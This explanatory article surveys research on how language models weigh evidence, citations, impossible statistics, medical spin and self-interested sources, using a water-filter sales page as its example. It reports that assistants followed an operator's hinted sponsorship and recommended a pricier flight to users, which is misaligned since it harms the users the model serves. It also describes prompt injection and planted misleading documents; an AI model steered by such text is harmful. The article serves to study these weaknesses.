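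A better test would plant true and false claims in equal numbers, state how often the source is right, and test each combination under each label. The request would stay the same throughout and ask for the model's own best answer. If the model weighs claims, a source that is right 20% of the time should change few answers under any label, and one that is right 90% of the time should change many. If the model supplies whatever answer the prompt seems to call for, the label should matter much more than the accuracy. Zhu and colleagues varied the label and Shapira and colleagues varied the accuracy, but neither team varied both.

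The test could also change the content of the claim. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) describes a design in which a model answers a question and then receives one of two messages. One only objects, for example with "are you sure?", and the other supplies new information, such as a reference note. A model that weighs what it reads should respond much more to the note. For the filter page, the test could compare "it removes 97% of lead" with the same figure plus a laboratory report.

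In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) wrote documents supporting wrong answers to MMLU-Pro questions that all five of their models reliably got right. They asked for a few sentences of justification as well as an answer letter. In most cases the models followed the document. Only about a third of replies mentioned any conflict with the model's existing knowledge, and those replies were much more likely to keep the correct answer. The most common failure was what the researchers call silent adoption, where the model follows the document without any sign of disagreement.

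A model can notice a conflict without mentioning it in its reply. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, pointed out the conflict more often in their written reasoning than in the reply, so a user who saw only the reply would sometimes have missed it. Luo and colleagues also found that models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, where readers most need help.

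### Separating instructions from supplied text

Labels like "Evidence:" are weak markings because anyone can type them. Developers can also mark text with chat roles and special delimiters, and both OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to treat instructions inside documents as information. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* that language models lack the explicit separation between instructions and data that is common elsewhere in computing. This allows prompt injection, in which someone writes a web page so that a model will mistake its text for instructions.

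*ASIDE* (2025) describes a test of whether models separate instructions from input, using 9,160 pairs of the two. The experimenter inserts an unrelated command into either the instruction or the input, and a model scores well if it carries out the command only when it appears in the instruction. *LLMON* (2026) reports that training models on text with explicit markup for instructions and data raised their scores on a test with distracting commands from near zero to above 83%. Neither test measures how a model handles false statements in the input.

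A well owner might paste the filter page into a chat and type a remark underneath, and the model would usually receive both as a single block of text, with nothing marking the boundary. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested 20 models on 300 editing tasks. Each prompt asked for an edit of some pasted text, with a casual comment from the user on the next line. All 20 models sometimes worked the comment into the edited text. In one case, the user remarked "I barely slept last night", and DeepSeek V4 Pro added a sleepless night to the technical question it was editing.

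| Model | Comment on next line | Markers around pasted text | Markers plus an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 32.0% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.3% | 3.0% | 0.0% |

The instruction in the last column told the model to leave out anything beyond the markers. But 16 of 50 Python programs that Opus edited under this instruction were no longer valid code. A blank line, which would help a human reader, didn't significantly improve any model's results. The models seem to rely partly on whether the words fit the surrounding text. Opus never absorbed a casual remark typed after code, but it absorbed 81% of remarks written as code comments. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because Panthi and colleagues haven't finished checking how many cases their scoring missed.

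Chat roles are less dependable than the companies' rankings of them imply. An instruction from an assistant's operator usually comes first, uses the system role and is labelled as policy, so when a model ignores it, the position, role or label could be the reason. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, varied the three separately with the wording fixed, using 14 open-weight models and 1,080 scenarios. In one scenario, instructions from five sources each required a different style of capitalization, and Qwen3-8B followed the one returned by a tool.

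When two conflicting instructions shared a message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either one. When the instructions came in separate messages, that share fell to between 23% and 63%. Putting an operator's policy in the system role sometimes made models less likely to follow it. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed a policy placed first less often in the system role than as labelled text in a user message. Laddha and colleagues caution that the system role also put the policy next to the tool definitions, which may be the cause. The role did help in other arrangements. When the policy came last, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models followed it about 88% of the time in the developer role, against 54% to 63% as labelled text.

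*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study of eight models, compared conflicts between system and user instructions with the same conflicts inside a single channel. Some models gave the system role extra weight and some gave it almost none. Others followed the system instruction less often than the single-channel comparison predicted, and Llama-3.1-8B followed it in only 10% of conflicts. Users would rarely learn about a conflict from the reply. Laddha and colleagues searched for phrases that flag or hedge a conflict and found them in at most 2.92% of the replies that picked a side between two instructions.

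These studies concern commands, whereas the filter page mostly makes claims. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the well owner's problem. The researchers gave open-weight models 450 tasks in which trusted information determined the right action, then added a statement pointing to a different action. They marked the statement as either trusted or untrusted, changing only the marker. On a log-odds scale, the trusted version lowered the models' support for the right action by 2.08 and the untrusted version by 1.10, so marking the statement as untrusted removed only about half of its influence. Switching the marker changed the models' choice of action in only 5.4% of cases, probably because they still had the correct information. In 2.4% of comparisons, a model that had chosen correctly chose wrongly after the researchers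 removed some trusted information, then chose correctly again when they also removed the untrusted statements. If an assistant's software marked the filter page as untrusted, the page's 97% figure could still influence the answer, especially if the assistant had found no other figure.

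## Do models check the claims that a page makes checkable?

The filter page's claim about lead looks checkable because it contains a number and names a laboratory. A model can give the claim more weight for that reason, since claims with numbers and named sources are usually sounder, but this habit is easy to exploit because anyone can make up a number. The model can instead test the claim by checking whether the numbers on the page agree with each other or by opening the laboratory's report.

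### References that persuaded nobody

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, ran an early test of whether references make web text more persuasive to models. To build their dataset, ConflictingQA, they had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and used Google to find real pages on both sides. They kept the most relevant passage from each page, about 365 words on average.

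In each trial, a model read one passage that supported "yes" and one that supported "no", was told to use only those two texts, and gave a one-word answer. The researchers calculated each passage's win rate against at least five opposing passages, with each pair shown in both orders.

The researchers then had an early Claude model edit the "yes" passages and measured how the win rates changed. Some edits changed the style by adding scientific references or background information, or by making the text sound more confident, technical or objective. Others made the passage more relevant to the question by adding keywords, or by opening with "The following text is about the question:" followed by the question. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end.

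The changes to style, including the scientific references, had no effect on the win rate or lowered it compared with the control. The changes to relevance raised the win rate substantially. An opening line with no information about aspartame therefore helped a page more than citing science did.

Wan and colleagues concluded that models neglect features that people consider important. But the models were arguably right to neglect references. The editing model was instructed to add references without changing the content, so they introduced no new findings, and the models answering the questions could not look them up. The effect of the opening line is harder to defend.

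The models were LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna v1.5, WizardLM v1.2, GPT-4 and Claude v1 Instant, all several generations old. Later models seem to understand disagreements between pages fairly well. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports that the models it tested noticed conflicts between retrieved documents more than 89.8% of the time, and matched documents to the side they supported more than 76.2% of the time. The order of the documents still affected the answers. Unlike the older models, newer ones also respond to scientific trappings, at least when these include a detailed method and statistics.

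### Statistics that can't be true

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether models detect when impressive statistics are impossible. They ran over a million trials, mainly on six models: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, and the open-weight models Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think. Newer versions have since replaced several of these.

Each prompt was a workplace chat in which four sources estimated the same quantity and somebody asked the assistant for its best estimate. In the three settings, an investment firm wanted to know what share of its customers a company keeps, a marketing team wanted to know the return on an advertising campaign, and a county health department wanted to know how many residents had a certain infection. The researchers varied how one source, an in-house analyst, presented an estimate and how many of the other sources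 agreed with it.

In the simplest version of the investment chat, the analyst had run a model and got 75%. A fuller version described 18 months of data on 2,400 customer accounts and gave a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 78%, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. The impossible version described the method in the same words but narrowed the interval to 74.97–75.03% and added a tiny p-value.

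Anyone with a calculator can show that the narrow interval is wrong. The standard error of a proportion *p* measured on *n* accounts is √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). Here that gives

√(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 2,400) ≈ 0.0088

or 0.88 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which is 1.73 points, so it should run from roughly 73.3% to 76.7%. The analyst's interval extends only 0.03 points in each direction, making it about 58 times too narrow. Because the width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the analyst would have needed about 58² times as many accounts, or some 8 million.

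The other two flaws take more knowledge to spot. The marketing analyst compared two groups of seven regions. There are 3,432 ways to divide 14 regions like this, and the usual test compares the actual division with all of them. The p-value therefore can't be lower than 1 ÷ 3,432, or about 0.0003, but the p-value in the message was 0.00003. The health analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between sewage samples and clinical data, but noise in such measurements limits the correlation to about 0.75.

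To measure the analyst's influence, Pradhan and Goley used an index:

index = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) ÷ (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources)

The score runs from 0, when a model ignores the analyst, to 1, when it adopts the analyst's figure. If the analyst says 75% and the others average 46%, a model that answers 65% scores (65 − 46) ÷ (75 − 46), or about 0.66.

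When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, an estimate alone had little influence on the models, but adding a sensible description of the method gave it a great deal. Valid statistics increased the influence further, and impossible statistics increased it about 74% as much as valid ones did. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones, while GPT-5.4 averaged 0.58 and 0.48. Statistical jargon that didn't suit the task had almost no effect.

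The analyst's presentation mattered far less when other sources agreed with the analyst. This is partly an artefact of the index, which becomes less sensitive as the gap between the analyst and the other sources narrows. But the researchers also looked inside Qwen3 32B and found that the words describing the analyst's method had less effect on its estimate when most sources agreed with the analyst. Polished statistics therefore have the most influence when no other source agrees with the one presenting them, which is also when a reader has most reason to check them.

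### Finding a flaw when asked

The same models could often find these flaws. Pradhan and Goley showed each model only the analyst's message and asked it, as a statistical reviewer, to look for problems. All six models criticised every message, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted only replies that identified the actual flaw. Every model caught the narrow interval at least 95% of the time. Five caught the excessive correlation at least 75% of the time, but GPT-5.4 caught it only 20% of the time. None caught the impossible p-value in more than 23% of reviews.

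In the group chat, models rarely raised these problems. Opus 4.5 questioned the narrow interval in about 15% of its written reasoning and the correlation in under 2%. Even when it questioned the interval, it endorsed the analyst 65% of the time. In one trial, Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious but decided to give the analyst significant weight "despite the suspiciously tight CI". Four of the models can answer with or without written reasoning, and their results were similar either way.

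The researchers looked for information about the problem inside the two open-weight models by training a simple classifier on each model's internal activity to separate valid numbers from impossible ones. They then tested it on a setting it hadn't seen. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, it averaged 0.87 for Qwen and 0.88 for OLMo when the message appeared alone, but only 0.52 and 0.56 in the group chat. The information that the numbers were wrong seems to have been hard to find once the models were combining sources, although it may have survived in a form the classifier couldn't read.

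The results differ between the three settings, which the averages don't show. In the investment chat, where the flaw is easiest to see, the impossible interval gave the analyst about as much influence as no statistics at all for three of the models. Opus 4.5 gave the analyst 72% of the total influence with valid statistics, 60% with impossible ones and 60% with none. It discounted the interval, though a careful reader might also doubt the analyst for reporting it. In the marketing chat, the models mostly couldn't find the flaw even when asked, so they weren't failing to use a skill they had. The failure is clearest in the health chat, where the false correlation raised the analyst's share of influence with Opus 4.5 from 75% to 84%, even though the model caught the error in 96% of its reviews.

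### Three prompts that ask for more care

If models have the skill but don't use it, an instruction might help. Pradhan and Goley tried adding three instructions to the system prompt, with the analyst again standing alone. The first told the model to think carefully and evaluate all sources critically, and it made no meaningful difference. The second told the model to verify that each source's statistics were consistent and flag any that weren't. The third listed the kinds of flaw used in the experiment, such as precision that doesn't fit the sample size, and told the model to check for them and give less weight to any source that failed.

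No prompt clearly lowered trust in impossible statistics without also lowering trust in valid ones. Under the second prompt, OLMo's index fell by 0.19 for impossible statistics and 0.16 for valid ones, and GPT-5.4's by 0.19 and 0.15. This is how the checklist changed the analyst's influence:

| Model | Valid statistics: before → after | Impossible statistics: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 → 0.50 | 0.67 → 0.28 |
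| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 → 0.42 | 0.64 → 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 → 0.52 | 0.39 → 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 → 0.54 | 0.48 → 0.26 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 → 0.48 | 0.24 → 0.36 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 0.71 → 0.81 | 0.65 → 0.70 |

Pradhan and Goley call the outcome blanket scepticism, but their figures look somewhat better than that. The gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, from 0.10 to 0.28 for GPT-5.4. However, Sonnet 4.5 trusted valid statistics considerably less than before, and Qwen and OLMo trusted impossible ones more. The checklist is also unrealistic, as the researchers point out, because whoever writes it has to know in advance what will be wrong.

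### The same trial in kinder words

The wording of a page can mislead even when its numbers are correct. Medical researchers use the word "spin" for reports that make a treatment sound better than the results justify. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on 30 pairs of abstracts from cancer trials. None of the trials had found a statistically significant benefit on its main measure. One abstract in each pair had spin, and researchers had rewritten the other to remove it.

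One trial compared two treatments for advanced breast cancer. Both versions of its abstract gave the same main result, a hazard ratio of 0.92 with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 1.14. A ratio of 1 would mean that the disease progressed at the same rate under both treatments. Because the interval includes 1, the trial did not show a difference. The abstract with spin concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective" as the other treatment, while the neutral one concluded that it was not more effective.

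The models rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients on a scale from 0 to 10, and they scored the abstracts with spin an average of 3.38 points higher than the versions rewritten without it. In an earlier study, cancer specialists answering the same question scored them 0.71 points higher. Some difference is reasonable, because the rewritten versions often restored results that the originals had left out, such as the number of deaths. But the specialists read the same pairs, so the restored results can't explain why the models' gap was nearly five times as large.

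When asked whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average (guessing would give 50%), and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. Even the models that scored above 80% rated treatments too favourably when an abstract contained spin. The models also repeated the spin when they rewrote the abstracts in plain language for patients.

A prompt did help here when Yun and colleagues had the models first decide whether the abstract contained spin and then rate the treatment. The average gap in ratings shrank from 3.38 to 1.14. Telling the models whether the abstract contained spin worked less well, leaving a gap of 1.94. In one example, GPT-4o Mini lowered its rating of the abstract with spin from 7 to 4 and its rating of the neutral one only from 3 to 2, so the prompt did not just lower both ratings equally.

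The gap was smaller, at 1.99 points, on a second set of 150 abstracts from other fields of medicine, for which GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions. Asking about spin first also reduced the gap by less. All 22 models are old by now, and none of these results shows how a current model would do.

### How far one result should move a belief

Even a model that reads a result correctly has to judge how much it matters. In October 2026, Igoe, Grand and colleagues tested this with real biological data in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* A model received a hypothesis, for example that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell. It then saw up to 16 results from related experiments and estimated the probability that the hypothesis was true. The researchers knew the answer from an experiment they had withheld from the model.

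Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 would rank the true one higher about 75% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74%. Their probabilities were much less useful. Igoe and colleagues scored them by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Half of the hypotheses were true, and neither model scored significantly better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. Both tended to state probabilities that were too low.

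On average, every model also overreacted to single results. The researchers measured this by comparing how far each result moved a model's odds with how far the outcomes justified moving them. An untrained version of Qwen3 that answered without reasoning overreacted most. When it multiplied the odds by 10, it should have multiplied them by only about 1.35. The two frontier models overreacted less, and a version of Qwen3 that the researchers had trained for the task overreacted least, with updates close to the right size.

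The models mostly adjusted their confidence in the right direction, raising it for supporting results and lowering it for contrary ones. They were less reliable at judging relevance. In the drug experiments, Opus 5 gave more weight to broad genome-wide summaries than to specific measurements that were more directly relevant to the hypothesis. A model that weighs evidence this way might give more weight to a filter's overall performance score than to the line in the report about lead.

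Another test had models choose which experiment's result to see next, much as a reader has to choose what to check first. When models picked a result directly, the best one reduced the uncertainty by at most 0.062 bits with its first choice, compared with 0.023 for a random choice. A procedure that used the trained model to estimate beforehand how informative each result would be reduced it by 0.155 bits. Choosing a good check is thus a separate skill from carrying it out, and models could improve at it. The study tests how models weigh sound data. It included no fabricated results, so it doesn't show whether they would catch a false figure.

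### Citations nobody can open

A reader can look up a citation, but a model without a search tool can only judge it by appearance. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) attached real and invented citations to true and false claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine. They tested seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, and had another model judge whether each reply was factually wrong.

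An invented citation raised every model's error rate on true claims. GPT-5.4 mini's rose from 17.6% to 37.3%, Claude Haiku 4.5's from 32.1% to 47.1%, and DeepSeek's by only 3 points. Real citations also raised that rate in six of the seven models. Naming a leading journal rather than an obscure one in an invented citation made no consistent difference.

Khurana and colleagues blame deference to authority, but the results on false claims suggest a different explanation for some models. A model that deferred to citations would accept more claims, both true and false. Invented citations made Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Llama 3.1 8B less likely to get false claims wrong. These three seem to have accepted fewer true and false claims, as if they treated the citation as a reason to doubt the claim. Neither deference nor doubt explains well why two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini did worse on both true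 and false claims.

A model could reasonably have distrusted the citations, because the study paired half of the claims with citations from a different field. Even the "real" citations for general knowledge came from science, law and medicine. The judge also saw the details of each citation, and may sometimes have marked a reply wrong for repeating an invented source. These results therefore provide little evidence about how models treat a page that cites a real and relevant report.

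How well a citation fits the claim seems to matter. *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis* (2026) reports an experiment that attributed false claims to invented sources, some chosen at random and some matched to the topic. Both kinds increased errors. Random sources had the larger effect on two small models, Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B, while matched sources had the larger effect on the more capable GPT-4o-mini. If that pattern holds for stronger models, they will discount a medical journal cited for a fact about pop music, but will be less likely to discount a plausible name like Ellery Bridge Laboratory.

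Citations can also show that several pages rest on one source. For *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) invented 100 facts, such as the founding date of a fictional town, and wrote five pages about each. All five relied on one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post whose writer admitted to guessing. GPT-4o-mini presented 96% of these facts as established and GPT-4.1 presented 62%, while GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 presented 0%. The last three accepted between 79% and 96% of similar facts that had independent records behind them, so general caution doesn't explain their results. GPT-5.5 had some advantage, because the researchers had used it to screen the examples.

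In a second test, all the pages were written in the same neutral style and differed only in who cited whom. Of the twelve models, only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus then distinguished sharply between facts with one shared origin and facts with two independent origins. Sonnet, which had a perfect score before, now presented most of the facts with a shared origin as established. Earlier, it had apparently been reacting to the forum writer's admission rather than to the citations.

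The knowledge that a claim is weakly sourced can also get lost when one model reads the pages and another writes the answer. Asked directly, GPT-4o correctly judged the sourcing in 97 of the 100 weak cases. When the model writing the answer received only GPT-4o's summary, 76 of the 100 answers presented the fact as established. Attaching GPT-4o's own verdict to the summary reduced that to 3.

### What changes when a model can look things up

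A model with a search tool can open a cited source, and the simplest check is whether the source exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3% to 13% of the web addresses cited by ten models and research agents had probably never existed. Giving models a tool that tests addresses brought the share of dead links below 1%, though the result depended on how well the model used tools. The models were checking their own citations, but the same tool would work on a seller's, although a working link doesn't show that the page supports the claim.

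Agents can keep looking when a database has no record of a source. In one case in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), which deals with errors in legal citations, an agent could not find a decision in a public database of court opinions. It searched the wider web rather than conclude that the decision was made up, and found a court filing that quoted the citation. *CiteAudit* (2026) also recommends web search, because bibliographic databases are incomplete.

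These agents were assigned to check citations, but an agent assigned to answer a question may have the same tools and stop before using them. *DRNOISE* (2026) describes a test with 100 research tasks. One task was to find the supplier that held a valid safety certificate and delivered all its March shipments on time. No single document gave the answer, but an agent could work it out from certificates and delivery records, and a second set of records confirmed it. The researchers then added one ordinary-looking document, in this case a short trade-press review, that named the wrong supplier.

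| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |

The agents could still find the records that refuted the false document. Agents that adopted the false answer tended to search less and read fewer records, and some had already retrieved the records that disproved it. General instructions to verify claims helped only partly.

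A formula in *DRNOISE* separates these two failures. If *r* is the chance that an agent comes across a refutation before it stops searching, then

chance of the false answer = (1 − *r*) × *a* + *r* × *b*

where *a* is the chance that it gives the false answer without having seen a refutation, and *b* the chance that it does so after seeing one. Suppose an agent finds a refutation 60% of the time, and *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.3. It will give the false answer 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 54% of the time. Better search alone, with *r* at 1, would still leave 30%.

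An agent is particularly likely to leave a check unfinished when it has several steps. If the agent has a 20% chance of settling for the easy answer at each of three steps, the chance that it completes all three is 0.8³, or about 51%, even if it never makes a mistake. Allowing it more searches doesn't help once it has decided to stop.

Other research agents behave similarly. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two open research systems and Google's Gemini Deep Research by planting documents that supported false conclusions. When asked directly, models consistently classified the documents as misleading, but the agents could still adopt the false conclusions in their reports. Warnings before the research and checks after it reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

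None of these tests covers the whole chain from a claim to its citation, the passage in the source, and the reliability of the source. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey from August, no current benchmark does.

### Checking the 97% figure

The three sentences on the filter page contain only one percentage, so there is little arithmetic to check. A longer page might add that the water contained 150 micrograms of lead per litre before filtering and 12 afterwards. That is a reduction of (150 − 12) ÷ 150, or 92%, which doesn't match the page's headline figure. A current model asked to review the page would very likely notice the mismatch. If a well owner asked it to compare four filters, it might not do the calculation, and the detail about micrograms could even make the page more persuasive. A seller who invented the numbers could also make them agree by writing 4.5 instead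 of 12.

A model with a search tool can look for the laboratory, then for its report, and then for the line about lead and this filter. A copy on the laboratory's site is better evidence than a copy on the seller's, which the seller could have altered. If the search finds no report, the claim may still be true, because the laboratory may keep its clients' results private. In that case the model should tell the well owner that it couldn't find the report and suggest asking the company for a copy.

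The model may instead find five review sites that all copied the 97% figure from the company. GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 might notice this if the sites cited their source, but review sites often don't.

The well owner can also ask the model whether the page gives good grounds for its 97% before asking whether to buy the filter. Having models judge the evidence before using it worked best on the cancer abstracts. None of these studies tried this on a sales page, and it would probably make the model less likely to accept honest sellers' claims too.

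## Do models discount a source that has something to gain?

A well owner who can't get the laboratory's report still knows that the company that published the 97% figure also sells the filter, which is a reason to believe the figure somewhat less. How much less depends on what the company stands to earn and how much it cares about its customers. Psychologists have a model that combines these two factors.

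### How a rational listener treats motivated advice

The psychologist Kerem Oktar and colleagues introduced the approach in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication* and tested it more fully in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025). In their model, a speaker decides what to recommend by considering what each option would bring to both people:

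value to the speaker = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's own reward

The number λ (lambda) measures benevolence. A speaker with a λ of 0 cares only about their own reward, and one with a λ of 1 cares only about the listener's.

Suppose option A gives the listener 2 and the speaker 10, while option B gives the listener 6 and the speaker nothing. The speaker values A at 2λ + 10(1 − λ), or 10 − 8λ, and B at 6λ, so they prefer A whenever λ is below 10 ÷ 14, about 0.71. Even a speaker with a λ of 0.6, who cares more about the listener than about themselves, will therefore recommend A, the worse option for the listener.

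The listener usually doesn't know what A is worth and hopes to learn it from the recommendation. Suppose A is equally likely to be worth 2 or 8 to the listener, and B is still worth 6. If A is worth 8, every speaker recommends it. If A is worth 2, only speakers with a λ below 0.71 do. A recommendation of A from a speaker with a λ of 0.5 is therefore uninformative, because that speaker would recommend A either way, but the same recommendation from a speaker with a λ of 0.9 means A is worth 8. If half of all speakers have a λ below 0.71 and the listener can't tell which half this speaker is in, the recommendation raises the probability that A is the better option from 1/2 to 2/3.

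The full model allows for speakers who sometimes choose badly and listeners who are unsure about the speaker's reward. Unlike a rule such as "distrust anyone who is paid", it predicts that a speaker's incentive will matter less the more benevolent the speaker is, and that an incentive the speaker shares with the listener will raise trust. A refund guarantee on a filter is a shared incentive, because the company loses money when the customer gets a bad filter.

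People seem to reason roughly like this. Oktar and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, 626 American adults judged advice about a credit card, a house or a prescription. For the credit card, the adviser was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, who would earn a bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Average judgments of the 16 combinations correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 to 0.99, although the researchers had fitted three of the model's settings to the participants' answers. In the second experiment, with 555 people, incentives increased trust when the adviser and the listener shared the pay-off.

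The model covers recommendations, but an interested speaker can also mislead by choosing which facts to report. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an investigator funded by a drug company who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. So a reader of the filter page should worry more that the company picked its best result than that it invented the 97%.

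### Sixteen recommendations and 300 adverts

In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested language models against the rational model in three experiments, starting with a simple game and ending with real advertising.

In the game, two players look at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimate the difference between the number of blue and the number of yellow. The first player gets easy pictures, and the second gets hard ones with the same answers. After guessing, the second player sees either a number the first player offers as advice or the first player's actual answer, secretly observed. Advice can be a lie, especially when the players are competing, whereas the first player never meant the secret answer to influence anyone. As the second player, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both moved their guesses further towards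 secretly observed answers than towards advice, and further when the players shared rewards than when they competed, so both can take a motive into account. When told to reason step by step, they became more trusting in every condition, and in most cases moved more than 60% of the way to the other player's number. People moved 34% of the way towards advice and 37% towards observed answers.

The second experiment gave ten models the stories about credit cards, houses and medicine. Each model rated all 16 combinations of speaker and incentive. In separate conversations, it also rated how benevolent each speaker was and how attractive each incentive was. Wu and colleagues fed these last two sets of ratings into the rational model to predict how far each recommendation should sway the language model, then compared the predictions with what it had said. A selection of the correlations:

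| Model | With the rational model | With people's judgments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The first column measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a model that rated a swindler as benevolent and then accepted the swindler's recommendation would score well. Correlations also don't measure how much a rating changes, so a model that lowered its rating from 7.0 to 6.9 as the bonus grew could score as well as one that lowered it from 7 to 2. And each model rated all 16 recommendations in one conversation where only the speaker and the incentive changed, which gave it a strong hint to attend to those two things. An assistant reading a single sales page for a well owner gets no such hint.

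The three models trained to reason before answering (o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1) did worse than the other large ones. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79 when the speaker addressed it directly, but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received the recommendation, as an assistant advising the well owner would be. These models are old now, and their successors may not share the weakness.

For the third experiment, the researchers took 300 random sponsorship segments from YouTube videos and removed the brand names. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B rated the quality of each product, the trustworthiness of the channel and how much the channel gained from the deal. Correlations with the rational model ranged from −0.01 to 0.19. Adding a one-sentence instruction to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised every correlation, but the highest was only 0.31. At that level, the rational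 model accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the ratings, compared with about four fifths for GPT-4o in the stories.

Length seems to be part of the problem. With the reminder, GPT-4o's correlation in one set-up was 0.39 for the shortest quarter of the transcripts and roughly zero for the longest. Models may also overlook a disclosure on a long sales page.

The drop in correlation from the stories to the adverts probably exaggerates the models' failure, though. The bonuses in the stories ranged from nothing to $1,000, but every YouTube channel was paid by a sponsor, and a correlation tends to shrink when one of its causes hardly varies. The language models may also have judged products partly on details in the transcript, which a sensible viewer would use but the rational model leaves out. Nobody checked whether the products were good, so the correlations can't show whether the models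 trusted the adverts too much or too little.

### What a "Sponsored" label does

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on whether AI agents choose a product less often when it is tagged "Sponsored". In a mock online shop, an agent picked one of eight products. The researchers shuffled the products' positions, varied prices and ratings, and attached the tags at random. They estimated that the tag would reduce a product's share of purchases from 10% to 8.9% with Claude Sonnet 4, 8.0% with GPT-4.1 and 7.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

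Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, found a much larger effect when agents chose between sales copy and a neutral description of the same software tool. Labeling the sales copy "Sponsored" reduced how often agents chose it by 26 to 34 percentage points in four of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, but by only 3 points in DeepSeek-V3. Wang treats these results as exploratory, partly because the test used product categories where sales language had already had large effects.

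The different setups help reconcile the two results. In the shop, the agent could compare prices, ratings and review counts, so the tag was one consideration among several. Wang's agents had to choose between two descriptions of one tool, so a slight distrust of one was enough to change the choice. The 30-point drop therefore doesn't mean the label made the agents much more suspicious.

Wang also added a warning to the system prompt that some of the tools were commercial partners. Claude then chose the sales copy 12 points less often, and the other four models barely changed. The warning didn't identify the partners, so an agent could act on it only by distrusting sales language in general.

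A "Sponsored" tag in a shop normally comes from the shop, not the seller, and means that the seller paid for a better position. Neither experiment tested a seller's own disclosure, such as "We make and sell this filter". Who discloses an interest can matter a great deal. When the operator of an assistant has the interest and hints at it in the system prompt, most models go along with it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that ten open-source models recommended a sponsored flight, at about twice the price of the alternative, 46.9% of the time on average. When users asked for a neutral comparison table first, the rate fell to 1.0%.

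### Doctors, economists and the public

People also react inconsistently when they learn that a source has something to gain. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014), 354 French general practitioners each read the abstract of one real drug trial and rated their confidence in its conclusion from 0 to 10. All 75 trials had industry funding and favourable conclusions. Compared with abstracts that mentioned neither funding nor conflicts of interest, those that named the funder raised average confidence by 0.2 points, and those that named both the funder and the authors' conflicts of interest lowered it by 0.4. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the researchers had designed the study to detect large effects, and their data are still compatible with the fuller disclosure lowering confidence by up to 1.3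 points.

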